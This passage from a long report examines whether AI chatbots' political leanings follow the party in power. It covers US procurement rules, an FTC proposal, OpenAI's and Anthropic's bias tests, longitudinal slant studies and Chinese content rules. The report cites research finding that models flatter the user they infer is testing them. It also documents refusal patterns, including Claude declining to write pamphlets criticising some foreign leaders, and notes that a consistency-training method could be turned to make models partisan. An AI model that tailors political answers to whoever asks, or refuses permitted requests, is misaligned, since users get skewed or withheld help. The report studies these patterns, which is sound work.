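An agency can ask for more when the planned use calls for it, as it might for a public chatbot. It can request the methods and results of the seller's bias tests, and details of any training done abroad. It can also ask what the seller changed to comply with the rules of any other government, such as a US state or the European Union. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

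OMB's guidance leaves the words "such as DEI" out of its version of the neutrality principle, so a seller that reads only the guidance would find a standard that applies equally to left and right.

OMB also tells agencies to treat the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a problem. That wording could expose sellers to False Claims Act liability, which depends on whether a false statement was material to the government's decision to pay.

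However, the guidance sets no pass mark for bias and no standard test. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A company could probably satisfy most agencies with documents it already has, without changing its model.

### Missouri's letters

Two weeks before Trump's order, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that chatbots had put Trump last when a user asked them to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records about how the companies had designed their chatbots.

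A ranking of presidents is mostly a matter of opinion, so Bailey was objecting to a view rather than a factual error. Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly given the neutral response by declining to rank them, and Microsoft received a letter anyway. If staying neutral doesn't protect a company from such complaints, the company has more reason to find out what the official wants its chatbot to say.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

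The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has made a similar argument about deception. In December 2025 Trump ordered it to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers conflict with federal law. The deadline was 90 days, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, more than three months after the deadline.

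The FTC reasons that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its chatbot towards ideological goals may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The proposal's main example is Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discrimination. Rozen and Godoy (2026) explain in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies could break federal law by training chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups.

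The proposal would reach much further than the July 2025 order, because it covers companies that market AI systems whether or not they sell to the government. The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC's list of possible motives for steering a chatbot includes public pressure and the developer's own policy preferences. The proposal could also apply to a company that pleased the government by quietly making its chatbot more favourable to a president, because this would mislead consumers in the same way.

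The proposal has critics and some partial support. The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw it, arguing that it would make the agency a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough and that the agency has no power to override state laws in this way. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares it to the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress curbed the agency's powers. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, accepts that the integrity of AI systems is becoming a consumer protection issue, since people use them for financial and medical decisions.

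The Federal Register classes the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal and gives no effective date. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the FTC as processing the responses.

### OpenAI's bias evaluation

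Eight days before Trump's order, OpenAI announced in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) that it was working on new tests of political bias. It published the results on 9 October in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025).

The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each. On the US border with Mexico, for example, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The emotionally charged conservative version says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military. The charged liberal version criticizes "racist border militarization". The other two each lean towards one side in calmer language.

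Another AI model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI wrote example answers to show the grader what an objective response looks like, and even these don't score 0.

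OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two of its older models. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral or mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did, which gives some support to conservative complaints.

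OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, almost 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold. OpenAI also wrote the reference answers and graded the responses with its own model, so the test measures how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity.

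### Anthropic's even-handedness test

Anthropic's test, published on 13 November 2025, gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for essays supporting the Democratic and Republican positions on health care. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the requests range from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

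| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. It also warns that system prompts can appreciably affect results, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with one. Llama's score is the least certain. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, the graders disagreed most about Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this partly to GPT-5 sometimes accepting polite answers that didn't do what the user had asked.

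Anthropic measured refusals and counterarguments separately. Llama refused 9% of the time, the two Claude models 3% to 5%, and Grok almost never. Meta had reported a refusal rate below 2% for Llama 4 on its own list of debated topics, so the rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

A high score means that a model treats opposing requests alike, not that it is accurate. A model could score 100% by writing equally good essays for a true claim and a false one. It could also score well but lean to one side when a user asks for its opinion. Grok scored 96%, although xAI had changed its instructions in ways that moved its answers to survey questions to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

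Later Claude models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On this measure, Claude hardly changed after the government issued its guidance, though a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve. Anthropic also said it was working with three outside groups, including the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

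### What the dates suggest

Anthropic's training for even-handedness seems to have started before the government asked for anything like it. The company says it has used character traits for this purpose since early 2024, when Biden was president. One is that Claude should respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Anthropic began reporting bias results for each new model in February 2025, a month after Trump's inauguration but five months before his order.

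Anthropic's publicity is easier to connect to government pressure. Fortune (2025) noted that the company was promoting its neutrality just as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Around the same time, Anthropic added instructions on political even-handedness to Claude's system prompt. A company responding to political pressure would probably start with the system prompt, but Anthropic would also have wanted Claude to do well on a test it was about to publish.

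OpenAI's dates are harder to interpret. Its July post came before the order but six days after Missouri's letters. In it, OpenAI said it had spent several months discussing ChatGPT with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, which suggests it was at least partly responding to its customers. However, OpenAI filed the post under "Global Affairs", so it may have had officials in mind too. Republicans had been complaining about chatbots since the Gemini episode, and a company could have anticipated an order like Trump's.

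The improvement in GPT-5 is unlikely to be a response to the order. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, 15 days after Trump signed the order. The company could have adjusted the system prompt in that time, but it also reported that GPT-5 was more robust to charged questions, which is harder to achieve with a few new instructions.

Google had tried to stay out of election politics before Trump returned to office. In December 2023 it announced that Gemini would limit its answers to questions about elections around the world. When Gemini refused to discuss the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, a spokesperson said it was "responding as intended", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* (2024). Biden was still president, and such refusals annoyed Republicans, so the policy looks more like an attempt to avoid controversy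 than an attempt to please the party in power.

Companies may also have influenced the government. A month after Anthropic published its test, OMB gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a method sellers might describe to agencies. If a company's own test becomes an accepted way to prove neutrality, that company gains an advantage over its competitors, who may have to explain lower scores.

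None of the companies publicly opposed the FTC's proposal when it came out. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that Google declined to comment and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions. Anthropic kept publishing its even-handedness scores in 2026 after its dispute with the Pentagon began. This is slight evidence that the scores were not mainly meant to win the administration's favour, though Anthropic still had other government customers to consider.

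The dates suggest that government pressure affected how much companies measured and advertised neutrality more than it affected how they trained their models. Both companies had commercial reasons to do this work anyway, and without their internal records it is hard to tell how much the pressure sped it up.

### One model for everyone

A company that wants federal contracts could build a separate model for the government, or it could change the model that all its customers use. The choice depends on the relative costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that federal contracts would bring in $50 million a year before the cost of complying. A separate model would cost $30 million a year to train, test and maintain, leaving $20 million. Changing the shared model would cost $10 million and drive away $5 million of other business, leaving $35 million. The company would therefore change the model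 for everyone, even though only the government asked for it. It would build a separate model only if changing the shared one drove away more than $20 million of business.

Developers also have practical reasons to keep a single model. Agencies often buy models through resellers or inside other software, so a developer may not know which copies the government will use. A separate government version would make people ask which version the company considered honest, and journalists could put the same question to both and publish the difference.

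But government versions can be very cheap if they differ only in their system prompt or filters. OMB expects some products to work this way, since it lets agencies ask whether they can add their own instructions to the developer's. An agency could then ask for shorter answers or block discussion of elections without affecting anyone else. Government demands are therefore most likely to change the public's chatbot when they concern what a model learned in training, such as how it describes racism or climate change.

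### Is the order neutral?

Defenders of the order can point to its text, which forbids developers to build in partisan judgments of any kind. A chatbot that secretly favoured Republicans would clearly break the rule too. The government also has a legitimate interest in accuracy as a customer. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise historical records doesn't want it to change the race of the people in them. Under the order, OMB must also avoid excessive detail and leave companies free to take different approaches.

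Defenders can add that the Biden administration also had goals for AI. According to Brookings, Biden's executive order warned that irresponsible use of AI had worsened discrimination, and it emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination, especially in the government's own use of AI. If companies trained their models with those concerns in mind, Trump's order may partly undo the effects of that earlier pressure.

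Critics reply that the order names only one ideology. Its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which researchers study and debate. If a model explains the evidence for systemic racism, one judge might decide that it follows the truth-seeking principle and another that it breaks the neutrality principle. The officials who make that judgment work for the president, who has described the problem as "woke Marxist lunacy".

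That uncertainty gives companies a financial reason to please the administration. If a seller can't predict which answers an agency will call ideological, its safest course is to avoid any that the president's supporters would complain about. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, made this argument in a letter to Google's chief executive on the day Trump signed the order (Senator Markey's office, 2025). He called the order an unconstitutional use of purchasing power to pressure companies into adopting political viewpoints, and urged Google to fight it.

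Both sides have a point, because the order's wording is fairly even-handed but agencies might not enforce it that way. A good test would be whether an agency ever penalises a company for a chatbot that favours the president.

### When pressure becomes coercion

The Supreme Court considered informal pressure of this kind in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of pressing banks and insurers to cut ties with it after a mass shooting at a Florida school. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

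The court unanimously let the NRA's case proceed. It held that officials may criticise views and try to persuade companies to reject them, but may not coerce a private company in order to punish or suppress speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

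Missouri's letters come closest to crossing that line. As attorney general, Bailey could sue, and his letters raised a possible violation of the law and objected to what the chatbots had said about one politician. EFF warns that the FTC's proposal also creates the conditions for improper pressure, because it is vague and grew out of the president's campaign against certain views.

The July 2025 order is harder to challenge on these grounds, because governments have more freedom when they choose what to buy. But that freedom has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition affected what they said outside the programme. By the same logic, the government could more easily defend demands about its own copy of a chatbot than demands about the version everyone else uses.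 If a company changes both because that is cheaper, it may be hard to show that the government forced it to.

The law also protects companies only if someone sues. A company that wants contracts, merger approvals or export licences has little reason to sue the officials who decide on them. Pressure can therefore work even when a judge would probably find it unlawful.

### The America.gov chatbot

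The government began operating a public chatbot on 29 September 2026, when Trump launched America.gov to help people find federal information and services. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the chatbot's first-day answers contradicted Trump on several subjects. They stated that Biden had won the 2020 election and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. Its answer to a question about fraud in 2020 was that federal assessments had not found enough to change the outcome, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). Democratic politicians quickly shared the chatbot's answers.

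The next morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won in 2020, saying that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It gave similar replies about Obama's birthplace and the attack on the Capitol. But it still told a colleague of hers in Arkansas that Biden had won, and by the afternoon Lotz was getting direct answers again. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on other matters that day, telling the news agency AFP, The Straits Times' source, that official figures did not support his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

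Nobody outside the government and its suppliers knows whether anyone changed the chatbot's behaviour or, if so, who did. The White House said only that it would keep updating America.gov to provide accurate information. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's restrictions.

The refusals used similar wording and appeared a day after embarrassing headlines, which is consistent with someone adding an instruction or a filter. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, told Lotz that the restrictions could be shaping answers to suit the president or his party, but that chance could also explain the differences. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered other innocent explanations. Gemini and Grok may respond differently to the same question, and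 a question about a disputed election may be close to the point where the chatbot refuses to answer because the topic is too political. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours, so two people asking at the same time could see replies generated under different conditions.

If someone did add an instruction, it might not have been Google or xAI. A chatbot's operator can usually change its system prompt without the developer's help and without affecting the public versions of Gemini and Grok. A refusal to say who won an election would still be odd under Trump's own order, which requires the models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully.

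## Do the political leanings of AI models follow the party in power?

A model has a political slant if measurements show that its answers tend to favour one side's arguments or positions. If AI companies follow the party in power, American models should have shifted right after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, or after his order against "woke AI" that July. Many researchers have measured slant since then, but very few asked the same questions before and after those dates.

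### How researchers measure slant

One way to measure a chatbot's political leanings is to give it a questionnaire written for people. For example, the chatbot has to agree or disagree that some murderers deserve to be executed, and agreeing counts as leaning right. Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and two scales, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian).

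The test's publishers don't reveal how they score each statement. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, therefore had people and language models label the direction of each one, and then calculated:

slant = (net agreement with right-leaning statements − net agreement with left-leaning statements) / 2

All eight models in the study leaned left on economics, scoring between −0.57 and −0.92 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and all leaned libertarian on social questions. The economic score is a model's net agreement with right-leaning statements minus its net agreement with left-leaning ones, divided by two. Net agreement is the share of statements the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. For example, a model that agrees with 2 of 10 right-leaning statements and disagrees with the rest has a net agreement of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If it also agrees with 9 of 10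 left-leaning statements and disagrees with the other, its net agreement with those is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its score is (−0.6 − 0.8)/2 = −0.7.

Another method is to show readers a chatbot's answers and ask which way the answers lean. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, gives an example about the death penalty. A model made by the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness" and shows that human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and readers rated it as left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that US states disagree.

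A third method is to record which side's arguments appear in each answer. Alibaba's answer would count as left-leaning because it contains only arguments for abolition, and Google's would count as balanced.

Readers' ratings and argument counts can both make an accurate answer look biased. Readers may see a correct answer as partisan if it contradicts their party, and a model may give only one side because the evidence is one-sided. This is why Andrew Hall, a political economist who helped run the study that Harrison describes, calls neutrality "not a panacea".

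### Slant during Trump's second term

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer published their study in May 2025. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of answers by 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote each answer. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived more slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. Participants saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral. They saw the second most slant in the models of Elon Musk's xAI, although Musk had been promising a less "woke" chatbot since 2023.

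That study came only four months after the inauguration, so companies had trained many of the models before it. The Washington Post's test of June 2026, whose date Wulfsohn (2026) gives in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, is more informative. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all released the models it covered after Trump's July 2025 order. The Post recorded which side's arguments appeared in each answer, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports these results:

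| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek, China) | 70% |
| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in the other 57%. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones.

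These results are a serious problem for the idea that companies adjust their products to suit whoever governs. Republicans had held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for 17 months, yet five of the six models still leaned left. OpenAI's chief executive had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, but its model leaned furthest from Trump's party. The idea that companies follow the average American customer doesn't explain GPT-5.5's answers well either, since they included an argument against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

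DeepSeek's result suggests a simpler explanation. A Chinese company has little reason to take the Democrats' side on American domestic issues, so its model probably picked up this slant from training data or methods it shares with American developers. The Decoder similarly suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots or on their answers.

Grok's answer on transgender rights was an exception because it gave only right-leaning arguments. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at xAI intervened on the subject, since the answer matched Musk's public position. But it also matched the Trump administration's position, so it can't show whether xAI was following its owner or the government.

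Models also give the sitting president's record low ratings. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked versions of Claude, Gemini and the French chatbot Mistral to rate 40 actions by the last four administrations, twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 midterms. They scored each action's long-term effect on the American population from −5 to +5. The averages were +2.65 for Barack Obama's actions, +2.04 for Joe Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. Every version ranked the administrations in that order. The ratings don't prove bias, because some presidents' policies may have worked better than others', and Claude had helped choose the actions. But a company that wanted to please Trump would be unlikely to let its chatbot rate his current term so low.

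Slant is less common in ordinary use than in tests built from divisive questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used a panel of three AI judges to classify answers in real political conversations. They rated 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as neutral, 18% as liberal and 3% as conservative. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures were 66%, 20% and 13%.

### Asking the same questions again

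A model that leans left today may have leaned further left before the election, so researchers have to ask the same questions over time to find out whether its leanings have changed.

The largest such study is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 12,606 prompts, made up of 573 questions in 22 variations each, to 12 models almost daily during the 2024 election season, from July to November. The answers to some questions should have stayed the same whatever happened in the campaign, so any change in those answers probably came from the model. The researchers found gradual drifts and sudden jumps. Some jumps coincided with updates that companies had announced, and others had no known cause. The changes were often mild but appeared consistently across questions.

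The models in that study most often linked Trump with words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". Democrats held the presidency at the time, so taken alone, this pattern would fit the view that companies follow the party in power. The data end in November 2024, before companies had time to respond to Trump's victory.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* comes closest to comparing models before and after Trump took office. In late 2025, Brookings researchers gave the Political Compass Test to current chatbots, using the same wording as a 2024 study by David Rozado, and compared the results with his. They found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots had become meaningfully more conservative, except for Grok, which had moved clearly to the right. A second quiz, written by the Pew Research Center, still classified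 Grok as an "establishment liberal".

The comparison has only one measurement before the election and one long afterwards, so it can't separate a response to the inauguration from a response to the July order. It also can't measure the leanings of chatbots that won't answer, such as Gemini, which refused every question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused far more often than its predecessor, and when it did choose an option, it sometimes called the choice arbitrary. Such refusals could be a response to Republican complaints about left-leaning answers, but a company that wanted to avoid offending customers in either party would make the same change.

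Löhr and colleagues' scores also allow a rough comparison of model versions. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it described the model as less slanted than earlier ones. Llama 4 had the same economic score as Llama 3.3 (−0.92), but its social score moved towards the centre, from −0.81 to −0.61. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was less left-leaning on economics than Gemini 2.0 Flash but more libertarian on social questions. If both companies had been steering their models towards Republican positions, the changes should have been more consistent.

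Other researchers have found a small shift to the right. *Changing Tunes* put questions based on real changes in regulation to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over 36 weeks. According to Vasilyev's summary, the answers moved slightly to the right and hedged more, and these changes often came when a company released a new model. *“Turning right”?* ran more than 3,000 tests on several versions of ChatGPT and found that newer versions were further right, though all remained left-leaning and libertarian.

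We would expect a small drift to the right if companies were giving way slightly to the government, but also if they were correcting a left-leaning slant that customers disliked. We could tell the two explanations apart only if models moved past the centre, or if they moved back to the left under a Democratic president.

### Other reasons for a changed score

A chatbot's measured political leaning can depend more on how researchers test it than on when they test it. Gab built Arya to be conservative, and on both of Brookings' quizzes it gave the most right-wing answers of any chatbot. But in the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning answers 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or its training may have taught Arya to choose conservative options in a quiz without changing how it writes about politics.

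In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of measuring a model's position on politicians' social media posts. They showed 2,000 posts to Gemma, a small Google model, and had it answer multiple-choice questions, reply to the politician and write a comment for other readers. They excluded 540 posts on which the multiple-choice answers were inconsistent. All three methods gave the same position on only 49% of the remaining posts.

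Models also adjust their answers to who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three sets of political questions, changing only who the asker claimed to be, and collected 30,990 answers. They concluded that standard tests partly measure how a model accommodates the person it infers is testing it. For example, a model might answer a political questionnaire as if the asker were a left-leaning academic. If its developer then trained it to be less sycophantic, its score would move to the right even though the developer had no political aim.

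Companies can change this behaviour for some users and not others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations about abortion collected from Grok 3 in February 2026 and from Grok 4.3 that July. Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8% of its answers to the first question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. Grok 4.3 still adapted its position to suit conservatives but no longer did so for liberals. The change looks partisan, but the data are not enough to establish why it happened, and Grok 3 is no longer available for further tests.

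Finally, companies sometimes change a chatbot without telling anyone. Vasilyev noticed three such changes in one month. In one, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in mid-September 2026. It scored 8% or 14% of presidential actions as zero on those days, depending on its settings, compared with no more than 2.5% on other days. Its scores moved towards zero for all four administrations and returned to normal on the day Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. Vasilyev could not find the cause. A researcher who tested Claude only that week would have missed the return to normal, and might have concluded that Anthropic was making it more cautious before the midterms.

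### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Recent work suggests that developers can reduce slant with little effort. If it were very difficult to remove, we could infer little about what companies wanted from the fact that it persisted under Trump.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for bias that shows up only when a reader compares two answers. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to criticise Islam in the same way, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and mostly blamed extremists and particular governments.

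The researchers tested models on many such pairs, such as gun control and gun rights, and scored each model on whether its tone and framing matched and on how helpful its answers were. A model needs to do well on both scores, because it could match its tone perfectly by dodging every question, or be very helpful by writing propaganda for whichever side the user asked about.

They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model, using another AI model as the judge. For questions about tone and framing, the reward was:

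reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the scores for balance and helpfulness are multiplied, an evasive answer gets almost no reward, however balanced it is. To judge balance, the researchers generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. A second set of questions rewarded helpfulness alone. Each set had only about 500 questions.

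The model's consistency of tone rose from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. It beat every leading model in the study on both measures, including GPT-5.5 (38% and 76%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (41% and 73%). Gemini's score for tone is surprisingly low, since it gave both sides in its answers to 93% of the Post's questions. Presenting both sides when asked for an opinion is evidently a different skill from criticising both sides equally harshly on request.

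Developers can reduce slant without retraining a model. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer found that a short instruction to be neutral made answers seem less biased to readers, who said they would trust those answers more. OpenAI therefore had an easy way to reduce slant, a commercial reason to use it and a government asking for neutrality, yet its model still gave one-sided answers to four in five of the Post's questions. OpenAI may not have seen a problem, since its own tests had found very little bias. Either way, it evidently didn't do everything it could to satisfy the administration.

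The same method could also make a model more partisan. A company that wanted to please a president could reward answers closer to the right-leaning example instead of the midpoint. It would need only a few hundred questions.

### Restrictive governments abroad

American companies may respond more to governments that punish speech. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study of ten commercial models, including some from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its researchers posed as a user in Australia and made requests such as for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. The models were much more likely to help when the target was a government such as Japan's, Chile's or the United States' than when it was one that restricts criticism, such as China's, Saudi Arabia's or Thailand's. According to ABC News' *AI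 chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them about China's leader, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or Thailand's king.

The board could not determine why, but it suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have weighed legal risks. Fear of losing sales is a poor explanation for Claude's refusal to criticise China's leader, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Claude may instead have learned that such pamphlets can get people arrested, and become cautious even when the user is in Brisbane. The American government has the most power over Anthropic, and Claude was willing to criticise the American president.

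Osman and colleagues tested more directly whether models favour whoever governs. They collected posts by governing and opposition politicians in 23 countries, and published detailed results for five. Most of the nine models supported the opposition's posts more than the government's in both the United States and Russia. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, consistently supported 4% of posts by Russia's ruling party and 42% of those by its opposition. In Ukraine, the models supported both sides. These results look more like agreement with particular positions than deference to power. But the study classes the Democrats as the opposition, and some of the American posts date from 2023 and 2024, when a Democrat was president.

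### Chinese rules on model content

China has the clearest rules about what a chatbot may say. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. A technical standard published in 2024 calls for developers to check that their model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a second set. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a developer can't comply just by having its chatbot avoid politics.

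DeepSeek's answers are consistent with these rules. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about 24 disputed issues, five of which concerned China. DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five, including its treatment of minorities and its claims in the South China Sea. The other models mostly took the opposite side, though Mistral and Gemini also supported China's rule over Tibet. On the remaining 19 issues, DeepSeek disagreed with most models only once, over islands claimed by both Japan and Russia.

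Training data could produce some of this without any deliberate effort, because China's government has long controlled what people can publish in Chinese. A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 found signs of this in American models. ChatGPT said China is not generally considered a democracy when researchers asked in English, but said it depends on the definition when they asked in Chinese. According to ABC News, the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. Alali and colleagues similarly found that, in disputes between countries, models tended to favour the side whose language the question was in.

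Comparing a model's answers across languages can help separate deliberate changes from the effects of training data. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2026) found that training models to be more left-wing or right-wing using only English examples shifted their opinions almost equally in all five languages tested. A slant that a developer adds in training should therefore appear in every language, while one that comes from censored text should be strongest in the censor's language. By this standard, ChatGPT's answers about democracy probably reflect its data. DeepSeek supported the Chinese government even in English, which suggests deliberate training. But the study covered only Western languages, and DeepSeek may simply have used more Chinese text than its American competitors.

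Chinese companies' separate versions for different markets are stronger evidence of deliberate compliance. *POW* (2025) cites research by Buyl and colleagues, which found that Chinese models intended for international use differed politically from those intended for domestic use. The rules don't apply to services unavailable to the public in mainland China, so a company that was only obeying the law would have reason to make the two versions differ.

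China's example shows that companies can build a government's positions into a model when the law requires it. American companies can refuse to do this and stay in business, so they won't necessarily do the same to win contracts or goodwill.

### A test that would settle the question

A better test would need regular measurements that start well before a change of government. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for daily or weekly monitoring because researchers can't go back and collect the answers a chatbot would have given last year. The answers that Cen and colleagues collected in 2024 are public, so researchers could put the same questions to today's models. They can also rerun old versions of models such as Llama, which anyone can download, but not the versions of ChatGPT or Grok that people were using in January 2025.

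The test should compare companies that depend heavily on the government with companies that don't:

effect of dependence = change in slant at dependent companies − change in slant at other companies

Suppose the slant of AI models moves from −0.5 to −0.3 at companies with large federal contracts and from −0.5 to −0.35 at companies without them (these numbers are invented). The first group moved by 0.20 and the second by 0.15, so only the difference of 0.05 would be linked to dependence on the government. The other 0.15 could come from new training methods, changes in public opinion or pressure that affected every company equally.

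Researchers would need to ask each question in several ways, while posing as several kinds of user, and count refusals separately. They should include topics that American politicians don't care about, such as Japanese tax policy. If answers on those topics moved just as much, the cause would probably be a general change in the model. They would also need to track the opinions of each chatbot's users, since a company could be following its customers rather than the party in power.

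The most useful evidence would come from how companies respond when a Democrat next becomes president. A company that had been correcting a left-leaning slant for its customers' sake would have no reason to reverse the correction, but one that had been following the party in power would. The earliest scheduled date for such a change is January 2029.

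## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept its terms or lose the government's business. The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not how Claude answers political questions, but it is the clearest case so far of an American AI company refusing a direct demand from the party in power. Anthropic sold shares to the public only nine months later.

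### The demand and the designation

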